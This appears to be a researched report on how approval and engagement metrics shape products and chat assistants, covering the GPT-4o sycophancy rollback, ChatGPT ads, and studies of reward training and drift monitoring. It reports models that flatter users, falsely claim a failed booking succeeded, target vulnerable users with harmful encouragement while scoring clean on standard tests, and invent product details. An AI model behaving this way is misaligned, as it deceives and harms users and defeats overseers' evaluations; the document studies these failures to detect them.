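In all three cases, a short-term metric can rise because the product has become worse or less clear. Bing's users searched more because the results were bad, Google's extra ads got clicks until people learned to ignore them, and StubHub's visitors bought more because they couldn't see what they would pay. Google later measured the harm in its own ad clicks, but at StubHub the harm fell on buyers and the company had no measured loss.

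Defenders of commercial metrics can cite Google to argue that companies only need to measure results over a longer period. If a worse product eventually loses money, a company that measures long-term revenue has a selfish reason to fix it. Google made a large correction without pressure from a regulator.

This works only if customers notice the harm and respond in a way that costs the company money. People use a search engine many times a week and quickly learn whether its ads are useful. Customers who buy rarely have little chance to learn. Two-thirds of the visitors in the StubHub experiment had no recorded earlier visit, and people buy houses and cars even less often than tickets.

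Competition can also make the problem worse. IBTimes UK's *Pricing Transparency* points out that if one ticket website shows the base price and another shows the full price, the first looks cheaper even when it isn't. So an honest company could lose customers to a dishonest one, even if it cares about the long term and all its customers would prefer honest prices.

Part of the correction at StubHub came from a regulator. In April 2026 the company agreed to pay $10 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Announces StubHub Refunding $10MM in Fees to Consumers* (2026). The FTC alleged that StubHub showed prices without fees in May 2025, just after a federal rule began to require full prices for live events. StubHub told Fox Business that it disagreed with the FTC and that the settlement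 covered only three days of sales (*StubHub reaches settlement to refund $10 million to customers over 'deceptive' pricing*).

Long-term revenue is a better proxy for users' interests than this week's revenue, but even when the correction works, it doesn't capture all of those interests. It gives Google a reason to remove an ad only if removing it will earn more in the long run. That excludes ads that annoy people without changing what they click or how often they search.

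### Ads and shopping in ChatGPT

Chat assistants now face the same choices. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By 21 October it was extending them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. In August, the company said ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. The ads appear only on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription.

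OpenAI says it labels ads, keeps them separate from answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reported in January that an ad would appear below an answer if a product matched the conversation. OpenAI said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or alongside sensitive topics such as health and politics. In October it promised the same separation for a new kind of ad that appears next to generated images (RTTNews, *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation*, 2026).

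The promise matters because many people now ask ChatGPT what to buy. Its share of consumers' product research rose from 2% to 30% in two years, according to research cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). A recommendation in the answer could be worth more to a seller than a labelled ad below it.

Ad revenue could change ChatGPT's answers even if no advertiser influenced them. If OpenAI chose between versions of ChatGPT by ad revenue, it would tend to pick versions that prolonged conversations, because longer conversations leave room for more ads. Any promise about ads and answers therefore also needs to cover how the company chooses its models, including whether time spent counts in their favour.

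An outsider could test part of the first promise by asking the same shopping questions on plans with and without ads, before and after an advertiser starts a campaign. It would be evidence against OpenAI's claim if the advertiser's products started appearing more often in answers on the plan with ads. Finding no difference between the plans would be less informative, because if both use the same model, a change made to earn more from ads would affect both, much as the celebrity videos may have affected the control group in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

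The separation will also be harder to define as ads become conversations. In September, OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses with a small number of American advertisers. People who talk to such an agent get answers from the ad, and a business could train the agent to raise sales, much as Meta's team trained a chatbot to earn hearts.

OpenAI also has to decide which sales to credit to its ads. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*, advertisers can now send OpenAI their conversion data, and outside firms can link sales to earlier ad clicks. OpenAI is also trying experiments that compare regions to estimate how many sales the ads cause. It has cited early trials in which brands such as WeightWatchers paid less per new customer, but that could also be because the ads reached people who were about to sign up anyway.

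People who have already decided to buy are unusually easy to find in chat, because they often say what they plan to buy and when. A system that learned from sales credited to clicks would therefore tend to show them ads, as model A did. Learning from the regional experiments would instead reward the system for finding people whose minds an ad could change. That would be a better use of the advertiser's money, but it would also reward the system for becoming more persuasive.

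## What happens when chat assistants are trained on user approval?

Companies were training chat assistants on user approval before the assistants carried ads. Users can show approval by, for example, clicking a thumbs-up button or choosing one answer over another. People approve of answers that flatter them or agree with their mistakes, even though approval requires a judgment and so seems a safer target than time spent. Training on approval can therefore increase sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

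### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

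A signal can lose influence without changing at all. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.62. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

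The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a test that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

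The update passed OpenAI's review. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

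The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up clicks, so a good thumbs score showed that the training had worked but couldn't show whether the answers were better for users.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch.

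### Return rates and the version called "HH"

OpenAI's account doesn't mention growth targets, but a New York Times investigation does. The Decoder summarises it in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. According to the Times, daily and weekly return rates became the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In A/B tests for the April update, a version known internally as "HH" became the favourite because its users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management released it anyway.

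In both accounts, testers had doubts, but good test results outweighed them. According to the Times, a team named the exact problem before launch, whereas OpenAI says testers had only a vague sense of it. The Times account also makes the test result easier to explain, because people may well return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them.

### GPT-4o after the rollback

The version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder. This suggests that the new thumbs signal was not the only cause, but it doesn't rule out training on user approval in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much, leaves behind lawsuits*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices.

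OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among its users. So many people objected that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February 2026, officially because use had fallen and only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. The Journal reported another reason: OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

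By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. Lawyers and support groups for the victims allege that GPT-4o prioritized engagement over safety. Other users say it helped them, including one man who told the Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. These cases don't show how the model affects users on average, because people in crisis may turn to a chatbot more often than others do.

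In October 2026 Digital Trends, citing another Journal report, wrote that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, by OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI also said that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. However, simulated users may behave differently from real people in distress.

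Outside tests also suggest that the models have improved. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results don't show which changes in training were responsible.

### Chatbots rewarded for longer conversations

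Chai Research has published results from rewarding engagement directly. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes live A/B tests of a small language model that the company had further trained on novels. For every message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, a second model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

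Chai compared three scoring models. The first predicted whether the user would write back, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. Chai tested each model on a separate group of new users for thirty days, alongside a group with no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
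|---|---|---|
| User writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting for conversation length produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so this ranking is likely but not certain. Selecting for length may have helped retention least because people also write back to complain or correct the chatbot, which makes a conversation longer without giving them a reason to return.

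Chai could easily have missed this. It usually measured conversation length for twelve hours, then ran the month-long retention test only on systems that beat the previous best. A model that raised length by 3.6% would have had little chance of reaching the retention test, even though it kept more users than the one that raised length by 23.6%.

The results come from the company itself, and the paper still has "X%" in places instead of a number, so its details deserve some caution. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the selected replies were more flattering or whether users were better off.

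### Approval, engagement and retention

The evidence that companies use these measures to shape chatbots is stronger for some practices than for others.

| Practice | Evidence from deployed products |
|---|---|
| Training on approval | OpenAI says it trained GPT-4o on thumbs clicks |
| Training on engagement | Chai trained a scoring model on engagement and used it to select replies, but did not retrain the chatbot itself |
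| Choosing versions by retention | The Times reports that OpenAI favoured HH because users returned more often |

Training on user approval is the best documented of these practices, because OpenAI has described doing it. OpenAI has also partly confirmed using engagement metrics to decide what to launch. It says that its A/B tests include usage patterns and that good results from users led it to launch the update, but it doesn't confirm that return rates decided the launch. Neither its account nor the reporting shows that it trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations or bring people back.

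Training on user ratings and choosing versions by engagement can also produce different chatbots. At Chai, 84% of users' ratings were four stars, the maximum, and a scoring model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A company that stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could still get a sycophantic model by choosing the versions that brought users back most often. Another company could train on those ratings but reject any version that flattered people too much.

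### Training on simulated users

A company is unlikely to let a chatbot become harmful just to study how far training on approval can change it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) therefore used simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

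They tried four situations, in which the simulated users tended to reward bad behaviour.

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
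| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The original model had behaved well except in some of its advice about risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Not everyone in a therapy-like chat would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reran that test with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

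Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 approvals, but a model that can tell the users apart gets all 100, so training rewards it for learning to tell them apart. The simulated users' background information implied that they were either gullible or independent, but the result held even when the researchers didn't tell the model who was gullible.

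This kind of targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same as the original. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find about two with targeted users, and could easily mistake the harmful answers for isolated errors.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results:

- The researchers added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model remained harmful in the therapy-like chats, but it did better on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.
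- They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making one, which the filter was less likely to catch.

When the trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so this isn't conclusive evidence of deliberate manipulation.

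The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose situations where they expected problems and decided how the users would respond. They admit that their setup for advice about risky choices was unrealistic. A real company would also mix approval with other signals, as OpenAI did.

But the simulation captures one real difference between customers and paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. A customer's messages can reveal that she is lonely or easily persuaded, so the model can learn what pleases people like her.

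### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for customers, voters or readers makes models less honest. They trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people with different personalities chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to write more like the preferred versions. The other also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

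The trained models then competed with the originals on 1,024 new items for each task. GPT-4o checked for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the method that included the audience's thoughts. A model no better than the original would win 50% of the time.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Type of content | Share of messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
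| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The models had instructions to be truthful throughout. El and Zou also found that populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts became more common after training.

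The headline figures make these results sound stronger than they are. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 6.3% means that the model won 56.3% of contests instead of 50%. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one with the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Even the 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024, which could easily be chance.

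The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to dismiss. But the same training reduced disinformation for Llama, so competing for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This is close to the simulated result, so the simulated audience seems to have been a good guide to people's preferences, at least for sales. But neither audience used the products. A real buyer might return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone, and a company that trained on sales minus returns would reward its model less for inventing that detail.

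### From a mild preference to a sycophantic model

These experiments show that training on approval can change a model, but they don't explain how large the change will be. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the size of the change for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training on people's preferences.

The method first turns preferences into rewards. In the standard model, which statisticians call Bradley-Terry, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

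chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training next looks for a model that earns a high reward without straying too far from the original. The best solution reweights the original model's answers:

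new chance of an answer = original chance × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is how hard training pushes for reward, and Z is the number that makes all the chances add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use this to calculate how much any behaviour changes. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

If answers that agree with the user tend to get larger weights, the covariance over the original model's answers is positive, and training makes the model more sycophantic.

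Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.41 higher than every correction. Each one-unit increase in β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |

The raters in this example chose the answer that corrected the user's mistake 40% of the time, but a model trained strongly on their choices corrects it in only 24% of its answers. The raters' mild preference against corrections is enough to cause this gap, because training can keep pushing the model in the same direction.

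Weak training can also reduce agreement when strong training would increase it. Suppose that corrections always get a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the other one in ten, which are especially charming, get 4. Corrections have the higher average reward, so weak training (β of 0.1) cuts agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. But with β at 1, the charming answers become so likely that agreement rises to 50%. A team that tried weak training first would think it had found a way to reduce sycophancy.

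Selecting the best of several answers has a similar effect, even if nobody retrains the model. For the best of N answers, the formula is

change in the rate of agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than this one. The formula uses only the order of the scores. If agreeing answers always score a little higher, a system that picks the best of four will agree whenever at least one of the four does, which happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). It would make no difference whether raters had preferred agreement by 60 to 40 or by 51 to 49. Chai picked replies from four candidates in this way, and Meta's team used the best of four answers to train its chatbot on hearts.

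The formulas can't establish whether raters prefer agreement, which has to be measured with data. Training also can't amplify a behaviour that the original model never shows. If that model is confident enough in the facts that it hardly ever agrees with a false belief, training will barely change how often it does. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every setup they tried.

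### Are preferences to blame?

If this were the main cause of sycophancy, preference training should make models much more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training follows. Two of the models also had a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

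The table shows how often each version was sycophantic, in percent. The tests measured whether it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, whether it agreed with the user's stated opinions, and whether it affirmed users who asked for personal advice.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
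| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Affirms user | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences.

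This is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without training on approval, but much weaker evidence about the kind of training OpenAI did. Language models produced the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so these results can't show what training on real customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks would have done. The example answers used in fine-tuning may also pass on older preferences. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tunes partly on answers from existing models, which may have learned to flatter from people's ratings.

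The averages also hide differences between models. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic between fine-tuning and release on all three tests, and its score for agreeing with opinions rose by nearly 14 points. Most of that rise came after preference training.

#### Sycophancy from harmless-looking data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". It gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

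OLMo 3 seems to have become more sycophantic by learning from differences between the models that wrote the answers in its preference data. In nearly half of the roughly 260,000 pairs of answers, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a very small model, because the developers wanted OLMo 3 to learn from the difference in quality. The large model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The data seemed unlikely to teach sycophancy directly, since only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded the model for giving in to a mistaken user.

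To test this, Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers. OLMo 3 then gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% when trained on the same kind of pairs with the original labels. They also trained 15 versions on answers from different pairs of models. The ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results. Six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones had at least as large an effect. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect.

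So preference training can make a model more sycophantic even if no person ever preferred a sycophantic answer, which weakens the explanation that users get flattery because they reward it. Filtering flattering examples out of the data might not solve the problem, since the researchers removed up to 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible and saw little change.

#### Why the studies disagree

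Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers by about three percentage points, while Blank and colleagues, using a different test, found a rise of twenty. Blank's team challenged the model only once, whereas Yang's team used up to four increasingly forceful objections, some with justifications and citations. In Yang's test, the model already gave in 60% of the time before preference training.

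Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest a more general reason. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how sure it was beforehand and how strongly the user's claim influences it. They measure sureness as the model's "lead", the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it assigns to its own answer and the probability it assigns to the user's. They measure the claim's influence as its "push", which is how much the claim reduces that lead.

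A sycophancy test that counts only changed answers can miss a user's influence on a confident model. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, so the log of their ratio is ln 8, or about 2.1. After a user says that the wrong answer is right, the probabilities become 50% and 40%. The log ratio has fallen by 1.9 to 0.2, but the model still gives the right answer. A less certain model that started at 50% and 25% had a log ratio of only 0.7, so the same drop would have changed its answer. Only the second model would count as sycophantic on this test, although the user's claim shifted both log ratios equally.

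With this method, Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the question, and more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But they mostly kept their answers when a user said only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in more often than its base model, even when the researchers compared answers that the models had held equally firmly. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions abandoned answers they were sure of about as often as ones they were unsure of. They seem to have learned to comply with an objection instead of weighing it as evidence.

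Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection therefore seem to have different causes. This explains part of the disagreement, but not why Yang's base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Yang's objections gave reasons and Yao's did not, though nobody has tested both kinds on the same models.

None of these three studies trained a model on clicks from real customers. They show that sycophancy has several sources, so removing the thumbs signal would not eliminate it. They don't contradict OpenAI's view that the signal made GPT-4o worse.

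### Did anyone intend to hook users?

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from about 54,000 Reddit users. Some of these users thought ChatGPT deliberately ended its replies with offers such as "Would you like me to..." to keep them talking. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, argues that validation sustains engagement. Some of its participants felt drawn to flattery even when they recognised it.

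These studies of how people experience chatbots can't establish what a company intended. Others argue that there is no evidence OpenAI set out to get users hooked. OpenAI says it did not intend the effects of the April update, and the experiments make that plausible. Models became sycophantic after training on data that looked harmless, and a model trained only to get good ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate them.

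The word "sycophancy" can suggest a motive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word traditionally means insincere flattery for personal gain, whereas tests usually measure only whether a model's answers change. The paper suggests "agreeableness bias" as a more accurate name for what such tests find.

The view that there was no intent is strongest if it means nobody at OpenAI asked for a model that would flatter people into dependence, since no such request appears in the company's account or in the reporting. It is weaker if it means OpenAI wasn't trying to bring people back. The Times describes return rates as a central goal and says the company made ChatGPT more like an emotional friend to raise those rates. Even so, The Decoder describes the resulting mental health crises as unintentional.

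OpenAI's later decision to make ChatGPT warmer also has more than one possible explanation. It made the change in October 2025, after users asked for the friendliness of GPT-4o back. That same month, according to the Times, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The users' requests and the growth target would have led to the same change, so only internal records could show which mattered more.

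## Which measurements reveal that a metric is changing a system's behaviour?

A company can find out how its own system is changing only if it starts measuring early, because after a year of updates it can't go back and ask last year's users about last year's feed. Research offers limited help with choosing the measurements. Dean and colleagues reviewed mathematical models of how recommenders and users shape each other, and found that most of the work is about predicting or controlling the effects and little is about monitoring them.

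Because drift has several sources, no single measurement will detect all of it. A sensible plan is to run quick checks on every version, then add slower ones that involve real users.

### The same test for every version

The most direct test for behavioural drift is to keep the requests fixed and see whether the system's responses change. For a recommender, a team can save the histories of 1,000 test users and a pool of candidate posts. The team then runs each new version on this saved data and records behaviours chosen in advance, such as the share of emotionally charged posts in the top ten. The pool has to stay fixed too, because an event such as an election could change the posts available and so change the results. A test like this would have detected the clothes shop's drift towards more expensive jackets.

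For a chat assistant, the team saves prompts instead. Han and colleagues scored each version of Meta's chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts to predict how many hearts it would get, and they could have scored the same answers for flattery or false claims. OpenAI didn't catch GPT-4o's sycophancy in its launch checks. It was already researching emotional reliance but hadn't included that work in the checks. Afterwards it began adding sycophancy tests.

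The results of a sycophancy test depend heavily on its details, as the conflicting results for OLMo 3 show. A company that changed its test between versions could easily mistake the effect of that change for drift. It should keep the wording and number of objections fixed, and include both mild and forceful ones. It could also record how much each objection lowers the model's confidence, as Yao and colleagues did, because this can reveal a growing influence before any answers change.

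Dependence is harder to test because it develops in the user over weeks. A fixed test can show whether a model encourages it, for example by telling a lonely person that it understands her better than her friends do. Transluce's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence is evidence of this kind. A company has to follow real users to learn whether they become dependent.

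Fixed tests can also miss behaviour that only a few users trigger, such as the targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If 2% of users trigger it, a test needs about 150 randomly chosen users for a 95% chance of including at least one who does. Testing with matched pairs works better. The team sends the same request twice, changing only what the user reveals about herself, and checks whether the advice changes.

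### The mix of content

A team should also measure what real users get. One common tool is the population stability index, which lenders use to check whether their customers still resemble the people whose data they used to build a credit model. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies it to systems that combine several language models. The index compares the share of each category now with its share in a baseline period:

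index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a feed moves away from news and towards emotionally charged posts.

| Category | Old share | New share | Relative change | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 20% | 14% | −30% | 0.021 |
| Hobbies | 50% | 46% | −8% | 0.003 |
| Emotionally charged posts | 30% | 40% | +33% | 0.029 |
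| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.053 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the customary rule that an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, sets the upper limit at 0.2. Under either version, a dashboard would show this feed as stable, although charged posts had risen by a third. If news and hobbies had shrunk in proportion, charged posts would have had to make up about 45% of the feed before the index reached 0.1.

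The index can also raise false alarms. If a tournament lifts football from 0.1% of the feed to 4%, the index is about 0.15, nearly three times the value in the table. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small category can dominate the total in this way. A category absent from the baseline, such as a new video format, makes the index infinite.

A simpler measure in du Pisanie and colleagues' review is the largest relative change in any category, which is 33% in the example. The team chooses its own limit, which could be 10% for charged posts. This measure is also too sensitive to changes in small categories, so a team might apply it only to the few categories it is worried about.

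Statistical tests don't solve the problem of choosing a limit. The credit-risk framework turns the index into a test with known rates of false alarms and missed changes, which is useful for small samples. But with enough data, almost any change is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers goes from 50% to 50.5% in samples of 100,000. The change is very unlikely to be due to chance, but most people would think it too small to matter.

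The choice of baseline matters even more than the choice of index. Suppose the feed in the table changed over ten equal updates, and the team compared each version only with the previous one. Each comparison would give an index of about 0.0005. The ten results would add up to only a tenth of the index for the whole change, because the index grows roughly with the square of the change. The team should therefore compare every version with the original baseline.

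These measures can't show why the mix changed. They also describe the whole platform, so they would stay the same if half the users started seeing twice as many charged posts and the other half stopped seeing any.

### Guardrails and satisfaction

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen, even if it improves the main metric. For a team trying to raise time spent, the guardrail might be the share of users who hide a post.

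A small test will miss a lot of harm, yet teams often treat a guardrail as safe if the test finds no significant harm. If 10% of users normally hide a post each week and a test has 3,600 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 1.4 percentage points. The test would usually miss an increase to 11%. It is safer to agree beforehand on the largest acceptable increase, and to ship the change only if the measured increase plus the margin of error is below that limit. This also gives a team that wants to ship a reason to run a large enough test.

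Guardrails catch harms that someone thought of and that users react to quickly. To catch slower harms, the team can regularly ask a random sample of users the same survey questions and compare the answers with engagement. If people spend more time on the feed each quarter but rate it lower, time spent is becoming a worse proxy. Facebook employees noticed such a gap. According to internal slides that Gizmodo published, ranking increased the time people spent on Facebook but fostered worse friendships.

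But a gap doesn't prove that users are worse off. Suppose someone watches ten films a month and likes eight. A better recommender persuades her to watch two more, and she likes one of them. She now likes nine films, but her approval rate has fallen from 80% to 75%. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at Netflix. Updates to the recommender led people to give 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly. The researchers think the share may have fallen because the extra titles were ones people would otherwise have skipped. A team should therefore track how many things people value as well as the average rating. It should also survey people who have left, because ratings improve when a feed drives away its critics.

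### Holdout groups

The Netflix researchers could measure these effects because the company kept a random holdout group on an older version. Such a holdout is the best way to measure the combined effect of many launches.

The group has to be large enough. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user hides a post, a common rule is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

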